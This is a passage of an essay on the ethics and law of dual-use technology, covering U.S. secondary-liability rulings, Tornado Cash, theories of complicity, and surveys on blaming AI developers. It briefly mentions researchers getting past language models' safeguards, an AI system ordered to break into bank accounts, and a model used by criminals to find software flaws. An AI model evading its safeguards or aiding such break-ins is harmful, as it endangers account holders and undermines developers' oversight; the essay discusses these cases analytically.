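A company that accepts "all lawful uses" relies on the law, and on the people who enforce it, to prevent misuse after delivery. This is a reasonable default for most products. A firm that sells trucks to an army does not restrict where the army drives them, and an army could hardly function if each of its thousands of suppliers imposed its own rules of war.

Relying on the law is less reasonable when the law is out of date, or when the customer decides for itself what the law means. Amodei thought the law on surveillance was out of date. The Pentagon said it did not permit the two disputed uses anyway. If so, Anthropic's conditions would have had no effect unless the Pentagon later changed its policy, when it would have needed Anthropic's consent. Anthropic wanted this requirement as a safeguard, but the Pentagon saw it as a veto.

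The designation may also affect other companies. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Losing one customer is an ordinary business risk, but few companies could withstand being avoided by every military contractor. A supplier with doubts about a use may agree to it anyway, and the government will be less likely to hear about those doubts.

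## What courts ask before holding a maker liable

A company that relies on the law to deal with misuse also needs to know when courts will hold it liable. American courts have ruled on this in cases about video recorders, file-sharing programs, social media, guns and internet connections. They have seldom held a supplier liable just because it knew some customers would misuse its product.

### Video recorders and file sharing

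In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder. Film studios sued because people could use it to copy programmes without permission. According to *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the latest of these U.S. Supreme Court rulings, a lower court held Sony liable after finding that the recorder's main or most conspicuous use was infringing copyright. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). People could lawfully record a programme at home and watch it later, so the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and Sony was not liable for customers who made illegal copies.

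This test is easier to pass than the weak form of the dual-use argument, because a product's lawful uses only have to be substantial, even if they do not outweigh the harm. A recorder that people used unlawfully nine times out of ten might still pass.

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy music and films from one another's computers. The programs also had lawful uses, but in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that a jury could find the companies liable because they had encouraged infringement. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, had not tried to filter out illegal copies, and earned more money the more people used the software. The justices said failing to prevent infringement would not have been enough by itself to make the companies liable.

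Under this rule, the same program may be lawful for one company to distribute and unlawful for another that advertises it to pirates. The distinction makes some sense because advertising is evidence of what a company intends and also brings in more pirates, so the company that advertises probably adds more harm.

### Social media and a terrorist attack

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube. They said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit members and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS videos to the people most likely to watch them. A 2016 law allows victims to sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

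In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided and abetted an ISIS attack. The justices held that to aid and abet a wrong, a person must consciously and culpably take part in it and help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and the family did not allege that anyone had planned the attack on the companies' platforms. The justices saw the companies' conduct mainly as a failure to act. They feared that a different ruling would make any communications company liable for failing to stop its customers' crimes.

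"Failure to act" is a poor description of recommending videos, because the companies' own programs did the recommending. The lack of a link to this particular attack is a better reason for the result.

But a person can be liable without knowing about the particular crime. The justices relied on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a doctor during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there, but the court held her liable for the killing because she had spent years keeping the accounts and typing the letters for his sales of stolen goods. Judges in such cases weigh help and knowledge together, so someone who helps only a little must know more to be liable.

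### Guns in Mexico

In 2021 Mexico's government sued seven American gun makers. It said as many as 90 per cent of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. A 2005 American law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, but not if they knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico therefore argued that the makers had aided and abetted dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. It said the makers knew which dealers these were, refused to control them, and designed some guns to appeal to drug cartels, including a Colt pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

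In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. The justices had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the makers knew it. But the makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had neither named the criminal dealers nor given good reason to think the makers could identify them. The justices called the makers' conduct indifference rather than assistance. They added that law-abiding people also buy assault rifles and might like a pistol with an image of Emiliano Zapata on it.

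The justices contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the court had upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 times as much morphine. It offered him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that law-breaking doctors were buying from it. A gun maker that treated a criminal dealer this way could still lose in court. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* makes the general point in its title.

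### Internet connections

Cox Communications has about six million internet subscribers. In roughly two years it received 163,148 notices that people had used particular connections to infringe copyright. It sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony Music and other copyright owners $1 billion.

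On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Cox was not liable. Seven justices held that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority seemingly rejected an older test, under which a company was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

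Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. In her example, a customer tells a provider that he needs a new connection because another company cut him off after years of piracy, and the majority's rule lets the provider sell him one without any risk. Sotomayor would have let courts infer intent when a supplier is certain that a result will follow, as when someone gives a gun to a person they know will shoot somebody. Cox did not know enough to meet that test, because a notice identified a connection but not which member of the household had used it, or whether a neighbour had the password.

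Sotomayor's approach is closer to how most people would judge the man in the shop. The majority's rule is easier to apply because a judge does not have to work out how certain the supplier was.

### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

Unlike these companies, Roman Storm could go to prison. He helped create Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. A public blockchain is a shared record of cryptocurrency transactions, so anyone can follow the payments on it. A mixer pools many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot tell which deposit a later withdrawal came from. Donors can use one to keep a hostile government from seeing their donations, but North Korean hackers also used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. The mixer was non-custodial, meaning its developers never held users' money.

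In 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions (DL News, *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*). The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that supports him. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him, and his lawyers argued that his work on a non-custodial mixer was lawful. Prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering (yyctrader, *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). In August 2026 Failla postponed the retrial on the undecided charges to 26 April 2027, with the request for acquittal still pending (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*,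 2026).

The American government had also sanctioned Tornado Cash itself, but it lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court held that software nobody can alter is not property that the government may sanction. Crypto Valley Journal reports this and quotes the DeFi Education Fund's warning that if the conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code others misuse.

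The warning is exaggerated, but it has some basis. Unlike PGP's creator, Storm and his partners did more than publish code. They also ran a website through which people could use the mixer, and prosecutors say they kept profiting after they learned about the hackers. But the charge on which the jury convicted Storm concerns transmitting money that one knows comes from crime, and it doesn't require any wish to help the criminals. The dispute is largely about whether someone who never holds the money counts as transmitting it.

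### When knowledge is enough

In most of these cases, a supplier that only foresaw misuse was not liable. Courts may hold a supplier liable if it encouraged the misuse, as Grokster did, sold something with hardly any lawful use, or kept pushing its product on a customer it knew was breaking the law, as Direct Sales did.

The law is less settled about a supplier who merely keeps serving a known wrongdoer on ordinary terms. The justices in the gun case thought it "far from clear" that this could ever count as aiding and abetting, and under the Cox ruling it does not in copyright cases. But legislators can make knowledge enough for liability, as they did for transmitting criminal money. Even the law that protects gun makers has an exception for when a seller supplies a gun to someone she knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it dangerously, and that person then does.

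### Someone else's free choice

These rulings reflect the old idea that another person's free choice can break the causal chain between an act and a later harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give an example in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, he has caused the forest fire that follows, but if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it.

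The second person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free and informed. Someone who acts at gunpoint does not break the chain, and neither does a small child who fires a gun without understanding what it does. The first person can also be liable for giving someone else an opportunity to do harm. In the English case *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he fetched wallpaper, and a thief stole a diamond bracelet. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay because the reason he should have locked the door was to keep thieves out.

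The philosopher Alan Gewirth applied the idea to moral responsibility in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). His "principle of the intervening action" says that a person is not morally responsible for a harm if somebody else knowingly and intentionally causes it after her act. In his main example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks that if Abrams refuses, only the terrorists are responsible for the deaths. He defends Martin Luther King in the same way against critics who blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights marches.

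Both verdicts are attractive, but Gewirth's principle has a terrible implication in another case. A customer tells an ironmonger that he is going to kill his wife that night and asks for a sharp knife. The ironmonger believes him and sells him one. Under the principle, the ironmonger is not responsible for her death, because the husband acts freely and knows what he is doing.

A defender of the principle could say that the ironmonger did wrong by selling the knife but is not responsible for the murder. But the sale was wrong only because he expected it to lead to a murder. The victim's family would have good reason to blame him for his part in her death, not just for failing in his duties as a shopkeeper.

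King and the ironmonger both acted before someone else freely chose to do harm, but only King had a good enough justification. He had a right to march, and if he had stayed at home, violent people would have been deciding who could protest. The ironmonger had no comparable reason to make the sale, and someone else's free choice is not a justification. Blaming the ironmonger does not mean blaming the husband any less.

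Justification also explains much of the difference between knowing that some customer will kill and knowing that a particular customer will. Suppose one in 10,000 people who buy a kitchen knife will use it for murder. A shop that sells 10,000 knives can expect to supply one murderer, like the ironmonger. But the shop would have to turn away 9,999 cooks as well to avoid this, whereas the ironmonger had to turn away only the man he knew would kill.

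### Complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a better account of the ironmonger in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their view, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to somebody else's wrong and knows, or should know, that she is doing so, even if she does not want the wrong to happen. The ironmonger's wrong is his contribution to the murder, and he is responsible for that contribution. If he had planned the murder with the husband, the murder would have been his own wrong too.

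How much blame a shopkeeper deserves for a murder committed with a knife he sold depends on how bad the murder was, how freely and knowingly he acted, and how much his help mattered. He deserves more if he shared the killer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin do not require proof that the crime would have failed without him, only that his help might have been essential. So he cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the killer could have bought a knife at the shop across the road.

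Complicity can also be justified. Lepora and Goodin discuss the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and took some of the aid, but other refugees would have died without it. An aid worker who stayed might have been complicit in what those men did but still right to stay, and the weak form of the dual-use argument would allow this.

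The account is harder to apply to a gun maker than to an ironmonger, because thousands of people help make and sell a company's guns, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to a particular shooting. But the account gives a plausible answer to the defence that the makers were only indifferent. If they knew that some of their guns were going to cartels, and could have prevented this cheaply, they can be blamed for their indifference.

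### Why courts ask for more

Mexico suggested one such precaution, forbidding dealers to sell guns in bulk to a single customer. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that responsible makers "might well" impose such limits. Under the weak form of the argument, makers who refuse to impose them act wrongly if the limits would save many lives at little cost. The court did not have to decide whether refusing is wrong, because it was applying a law that Congress had passed to stop such lawsuits. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes Justice Jackson's complaint that Mexico was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". That is a good reason for judges to hold back, but it is not evidence that the practices are harmless, since legislators may protect an industry because it is powerful.

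Judges also have to think about how companies will react. A wilful copyright infringer can owe up to $150,000 for each work, and the jury's verdict covered 10,017 works, so Cox could have owed $1.5 billion. A provider facing that risk might disconnect a whole hospital or university because a few people there had shared songs. Someone who thinks Cox deserves a little blame can criticize it mildly without supporting damages large enough to have this effect.

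People also need to know in advance what the law will punish. The justices in the Twitter case admitted that aiding and abetting has no sharp boundaries, and the majority in Cox chose a sharper rule for copyright. Such a rule will let off some people who behave badly, like the seller who knowingly reconnects a pirate, so winning in court doesn't show that a company did nothing wrong.

### Laws on AI developers

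The law firm Knobbe Martens suggests that the Cox decision may matter for generative AI services. An AI company whose model has many lawful uses could argue that it is not liable just because it knows some users infringe copyright. But the ruling covers only copyright. Someone hurt in an attack that a criminal planned with the model's help could sue for negligence, and would have to show that the company was careless but not that it intended the attack.

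Laws written for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, barely address liability for misuse. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the rules, but the act does not give victims of misuse a new right to compensation. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care not to build models that could enable mass killing, and would have let the state sue them.

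Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The program therefore cannot count as Hart and Honoré's stranger with the petrol. Developers can still argue that a human criminal played that part, because the law lets them dispute causation and what they could have foreseen.

The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products, which covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026, goes further in one respect. A producer cannot reduce what it owes a victim by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the damage. But the victim must first show that the product was defective, which may be difficult if the model worked as well for the criminal as for everyone else.

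## When foreseeable misuse becomes decisive

A court's finding that a maker broke no law doesn't show that she acted well. Ethicists have proposed their own tests for when the risk of misuse means a scientist must take precautions, and when it means she must stop. Most come from the life sciences, but they can also apply to rifles and software.

### Harm that scientists should prevent

Kuhlau and colleagues (2008), in *Taking due care*, set five conditions for when life scientists ought to prevent a harm:

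1. Preventing it is part of their professional responsibility.
2. They are able to prevent it.
3. It is reasonably foreseeable.
4. It is greater than the benefits of the research.
5. People could not do the same harm more easily by other means.

They use these conditions to assess six duties that others had proposed. They conclude that life scientists are not responsible for preventing bioterrorism or responding to an attack. They think it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider how their work might do harm, protect dangerous materials and knowledge, and report worrying activities, though these duties also have limits.

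The main difficulty with the duty Kuhlau, Höglund and colleagues describe, to prevent "foreseeable and highly probable harm", is that it leaves out unlikely catastrophes. In Thomas Douglas's hypothetical flu project, the chance of an attack was only 5 per cent, but the expected loss was 5,000 lives. Their later paper, *A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2011), turns to the precautionary principle, which suits uncertain dangers better, although strong versions of it can forbid every option.

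### Negligence and recklessness

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else. A researcher is negligent if misuse was plausible and she never thought about it, and reckless if she recognised the danger and did nothing. She is to blame in both cases, though someone who deliberately releases a virus is more to blame than the scientist who worked out how to make it.

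Heather Douglas gives the example of gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit them. Researchers hoped to use them against invasive species, but some dropped particular release plans after modelling what would happen if a gene drive reached other populations.

A researcher who does nothing to prevent misuse clearly fails this test, but the test does not specify how much prevention is enough. A virologist might lock up a dangerous virus and then publish instructions for making it. Heather Douglas would not consider the lock sufficient, because she also expects researchers to ask whether the knowledge is worth the possible harm. That requires weighing benefits against harms, as in the weak form of the dual-use argument, and she does not explain how to do it.

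### When nobody can see the whole danger

Sometimes no single researcher knows enough to foresee the harm. Seumas Miller, in his chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's volume, treats dual use as a problem of collective action. He holds that people are collectively responsible for preventing a harm if it depends on what many of them do, none of them can foresee or control it alone, and they could prevent it together. The practical duty then falls largely on institutions that can coordinate them, such as regulators, funders and professional bodies.

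Mirror bacteria fit these conditions because separate laboratories could each complete a harmless step towards making them. A funder who reads all their proposals is more likely to notice the danger.

The difficulty is deciding what an individual should do when the institution is missing or bad. Williams-Jones observes that governments often regulate a technology only after it has begun to circulate. A scientist can meanwhile try to organise her colleagues, as Szilard did in 1939, but collective responsibility gives her little guidance if they refuse. Sometimes the institution is also the likely misuser. For example, the government that detains Uyghurs can't be trusted to protect them by overseeing research on recognising their faces.

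According to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *How do we take responsibility for dual-use research?*, Kuhlau suggests that ethics boards could bring researchers and security experts together to discuss dual use, as well as reviewing projects. This would help address gaps in knowledge, but it would not help against a government that intends the harm.

### Stop, study, inform or withhold

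Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, considers four duties that a scientist might have:

- to stop certain kinds of research
- to study possible misuse systematically, so that she can warn of it
- to inform the authorities of the dangers
- to keep dangerous results secret

Ehni imagines a scientist who publishes a way to make bacteria more harmful, which someone uses in an attack months later. He compares the scientist to someone who tells others where to find stones and mentions that people can throw them through windows, not to someone who hands over a stone and offers money for breaking a window. Ehni thinks giving out that information is harmless in some places but negligent if the speaker should have known that people nearby were looking for stones to throw. He therefore holds a scientist responsible when the work supplies something the attacker needs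 and the scientist should have known somebody might want it.

Even then, Ehni thinks the scientist's share of responsibility is low. The four duties are what Kant called imperfect duties. Everyone has them, but like the duty to help others, they leave room for judgement about when and how to act. A rule of never stopping research would not contradict itself, but no rational person would want everyone to follow it, because she might be among the victims.

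The duties can also conflict. When Urbina and colleagues studied the misuse of their drug-discovery software, they produced a list of candidate poisons, which they then had to protect. Informing the authorities may achieve nothing, as when the War Office saw no reason to keep Szilard's patent secret. Ehni proposes moving most of the burden to a joint body of scientists and officials, since scientists understand the research and officials know more about who might misuse it. This is sensible for biology, where such bodies exist, but Tartaglia had none to turn to.

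### The cases side by side

The next table describes each capability as its maker could have seen it, except where the added harm became clear only later. The atomic bomb has two rows because the reasons for building it changed during the war.

| Capability | Primary purpose | How specific and likely the misuse was | Severity | Added harm | Control after release | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
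| Metals | Tools of every kind | Certain, but a miner could not tell which ore | From single murders to fallen cities | Large for cannon, small for torture | None | Nearly everyone |
| Tartaglia's gunnery | Hitting targets with cannon | Almost certain, by any reader at war | Deaths in sieges | Probably very little | None once in print | Attackers and defenders |
| Haber's ammonia, 1909 | Fertiliser | Possible, in a long war with a blockade | A longer war | Some, though nitrogen had other sources | Little | Farmers and everyone they feed |
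| Chlorine gas, 1915 | Disabling or killing soldiers | Certain, since Haber organised the attack | About 1,000 deaths in the first attack | Large, including retaliation | None over enemy copies | The German army, briefly |
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | Mass destruction | Plausible, by governments with other plans | Whole cities | An earlier arms race | None for the scientists | The Allies, as insurance against Hitler |
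| Atomic bomb, end of 1944 | Mass destruction | Plausible, by governments with other plans | Whole cities | An earlier arms race | None for the scientists | Perhaps soldiers fighting Japan |
| AK-47 | Killing or injuring people | Certain somewhere, but in unknown wars | Possibly millions of deaths | Unclear, since armies had other rifles | None over copies | Just and unjust fighters |
| Ferret flu virus | Warning of pandemics | Nobody could estimate it; few people had the skill | Possibly millions of deaths | Large only if the method was all an attacker lacked | None after publication | Potentially everyone, but rich countries first |
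| PGP | Private messages | Certain, by a minority of users | Serious crimes | Small, since the mathematics was public | None | Anyone with something to protect |
| YOLO | Recognising objects | Very likely, by governments and companies | From nuisance to persecution | Small, since others made detectors | None | Drivers, scientists and many others |
| Uyghur face recognition | Telling ethnic groups apart | Very likely, by one obvious government | Persecution of a minority | Unclear | None after publication | Hardly anyone else |
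| Drug-discovery software | Finding medicines | Possible, by skilled chemists | Possibly mass poisoning | Small, except for state programmes | Good if the company runs it as a service | Patients |
| GLM-5.3 | General work, including finding software flaws | Almost certain, by unknown criminals | Costly break-ins | Perhaps access ten weeks earlier | None once the weights were public | Defenders, researchers and attackers |
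| Claude for the Pentagon | General assistance | Disputed, by a known customer | Wrongful killing or mass surveillance | Small, since rivals would supply a model | Mostly over future versions | An army and the people it defends |

Most of these makers lost control of their work after releasing it, whether or not they were right to go ahead. Loss of control therefore can't be what makes it wrong to build something, though it is a good reason to think hard beforehand. The severity of the harm doesn't distinguish the right decisions from the wrong ones either. Haber was justified in making ammonia in 1909, even though it probably helped to prolong a world war. Publishing a program that recognises Uyghurs would be wrong even if it led to only a few arrests.

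Whether foreseeable misuse is decisive depends largely on how specific the capability is to that misuse and what people would lose without it. Misuse is most clearly decisive when a maker can name the likely misuse and hardly anyone needs the capability for anything else. It can also be decisive when the harm is unlikely but enormous and the benefits are available in a safer way, as with mirror bacteria. When a capability has many important uses and its maker cannot keep it from the few people who will abuse it, misuse is usually a reason to take precautions rather than to stop.

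### One changed fact

The two rows for the atomic bomb differ only in the last column. In 1939 the bomb might have protected the Allies from Hitler, but by the end of 1944 it no longer served that purpose.

Suppose that building the bomb would kill an expected 200,000 people through uses other than deterring Germany, and that Hitler would kill 5 million people if he alone had one. The bomb is then worth building if it has more than a 4 per cent chance of preventing this. At 10 per cent it saves an expected 500,000 lives, and at 1 per cent only 50,000, so it is worth building only in the first case, even though its other dangers are the same in both. Someone who thinks the bomb saved many lives by ending the war with Japan would add those lives to the benefits, and might still approve of building it in 1944.

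The figures are invented, but Rotblat faced a real change of this kind. Continuing a project can become wrong even if starting it was right, so a maker has to reconsider her reasons as the facts change.

### Where the tests disagree

The tests give different results for the AK-47, the ferret flu virus and GLM-5.3. The AK-47 fails Forge's test of primary purpose because it exists to kill. Its designer might not be to blame under Kuhlau and colleagues' conditions, since killers could easily have used other rifles. The weak form gives no clear answer without an estimate of how many people the rifle protected.

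The virus passes Forge's test because researchers made it to warn of pandemics. A duty to avoid only highly probable harm would not rule it out either. But the danger was plausible, so Heather Douglas would ask what the researchers did about it and whether the knowledge was worth the risk. Misuse of the rifle was certain but spread over many separate killings, whereas the virus might never hurt anyone or might kill millions. The rifle is therefore worse if we judge mainly by probability, but the virus may be worse if we multiply probability by severity.

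Z.ai gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, so it did not ignore the danger. Whether this was enough to avoid recklessness depends on how much a longer delay would have helped. Ehni's duty to withhold might have required more time. Z.ai could not stop its competitors by waiting, so on Seumas Miller's approach, part of the problem is the lack of a body that could hold every developer to the same delay.

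### How people judge those who enable harm

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would think about a case, and some researchers have tested such claims. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports three online experiments with 240 Americans each. Every participant read one short story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom. In one version John pushes the cart. In others he removes a rock that would have stopped it, puts down a rock that keeps Tom from escaping, or fails to stop the cart. Half the stories said John knew Tom would get hurt, and half said he could not have known.

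When participants could choose only between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", they disagreed about the stories in which John moves a rock. Of those who read that he knowingly removed a rock, 63 per cent chose "doing". A new group could also choose "enabling harm", which was their most common answer for both kinds of rock story. In the third experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

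| What John does | He knows Tom will get hurt | He could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Puts a rock in Tom's way | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped the cart | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Fails to stop the cart | 4.3 | 2.6 |

Participants treated a person who knowingly enabled harm much like one who did it, and a person who innocently enabled harm much like one who only allowed it. This suggests that knowledge matters more for enablers than for people who do harm directly. But participants may have understood "enabling" differently. When John innocently pushed the cart, 53 per cent also called that enabling, perhaps because the word sounded less like an accusation.

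John's position is only roughly like a maker's, since no second person chooses to hurt Tom and moving the rock benefits no one. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a case closer to dual use. They told 81 people in Britain and America about a malicious user who ordered an AI system to break into bank accounts. The developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but had released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the user an average of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. They thought the developer was better able than the user to foresee the harm.

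Adding a developer to the story did not reduce blame for the malicious user, whom a different group had given a blame rating of 87 in a version without one. It did reduce blame for a user who only asked the AI to make money quickly and never mentioned hacking. Participants gave this user 50 when the story had no developer. Another 78 people read a version in which the developer had failed to test the AI properly. They gave the developer 82 and the user 36, even though this version added that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Carro and Lagnado did not include a careful developer, so their results do not show how much people would blame a developer just for making a system that someone else misuses.

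Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. In one case, a fan uses an AI tool and some older software to make fake recordings of an influencer as a kidnap victim. He shares them with other fans, and a scammer plays one to her husband, who pays $100,000. The scammer is never found, so the jurors divide the fault among the couple, the fan, the AI company and the AI itself. The story gives no evidence that the scammer used the AI recording, but 16 per cent of the jurors' answers gave the AI some fault.

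Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Across the four cases, 97 answers had blamed the AI. In 71 of these, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user rather than all of it going to the company. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's share if their proportions stay the same. If a juror had given the company 40 per cent and the AI 15, the company's share would rise to 47 per cent, not 55. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers.

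### Why a survey cannot decide the question

These experiments help predict how juries and the public will treat makers. They are also evidence against the claim that ordinary people blame only the user, but they do not establish who is right.

People's judgements of blame can change for reasons that should not matter. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which a researcher sometimes gave an AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who thought the AI had a more human-like mind blamed it more and tended to blame the company less. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link of this kind, so the effect may depend on the story. If a company can reduce its blame by making its product seem more human, people's judgements are a poor guide to what the company did wrong.

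The stories also leave out most of what a maker has to consider. Somebody gets hurt in every story, but a maker has to decide before she knows whether anyone will. Participants did not learn how many people the AI had helped, or whether a competitor would have released the same system a month later. Even if a large majority of participants gave the same answer, we would still need an argument about whether those facts matter and how to count them.

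### Three separate verdicts

People who call a maker responsible may mean that building the capability was wrong, that the maker is to blame, or that she now owes somebody something. Any of these can be true without the others.

It can be wrong to make something even if the maker is not to blame, as when a government forces a weapons designer to work by threatening his family. A virologist who never considers how her research could be misused can be to blame even if the work was permissible and a careful review would have approved it. On Heather Douglas's view, she was negligent, but stopping the research would have been a mistake.

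A maker may owe something even if she was right to go ahead and nobody can blame her. A car company that discovers a fault no engineer could have predicted still has to warn drivers and repair their cars. Similarly, even if the Australian mousepox team could not have foreseen their result, they owed other people care in how they published it.

A maker's obligations depend partly on what she can still do. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible for harm from chatbots because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use them, even though they cannot fully control what a chatbot writes. Such a company can add safeguards or ban a dangerous user. Redmon could not do either for people who had already downloaded YOLO, but he could still warn other researchers. The researchers who got past language models' safeguards while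 studying hacking agents owed the models' developers a warning too, even if their research was justified.

The compensation a defendant pays can also differ greatly from their share of the blame. Under the American rule of joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant 1 per cent and a poorer one 98 per cent. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. This may be a reasonable way to make sure victims are compensated, but it does not mean the rich defendant deserves 99 per cent of the blame.

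Kalashnikov asked the patriarch only whether he was to blame. Even if the patriarch was right to say no, Kalashnikov might still have owed something to the people his rifle endangered. He could not recall the rifles, but he could have used his fame to campaign against selling them to governments likely to turn them on civilians.
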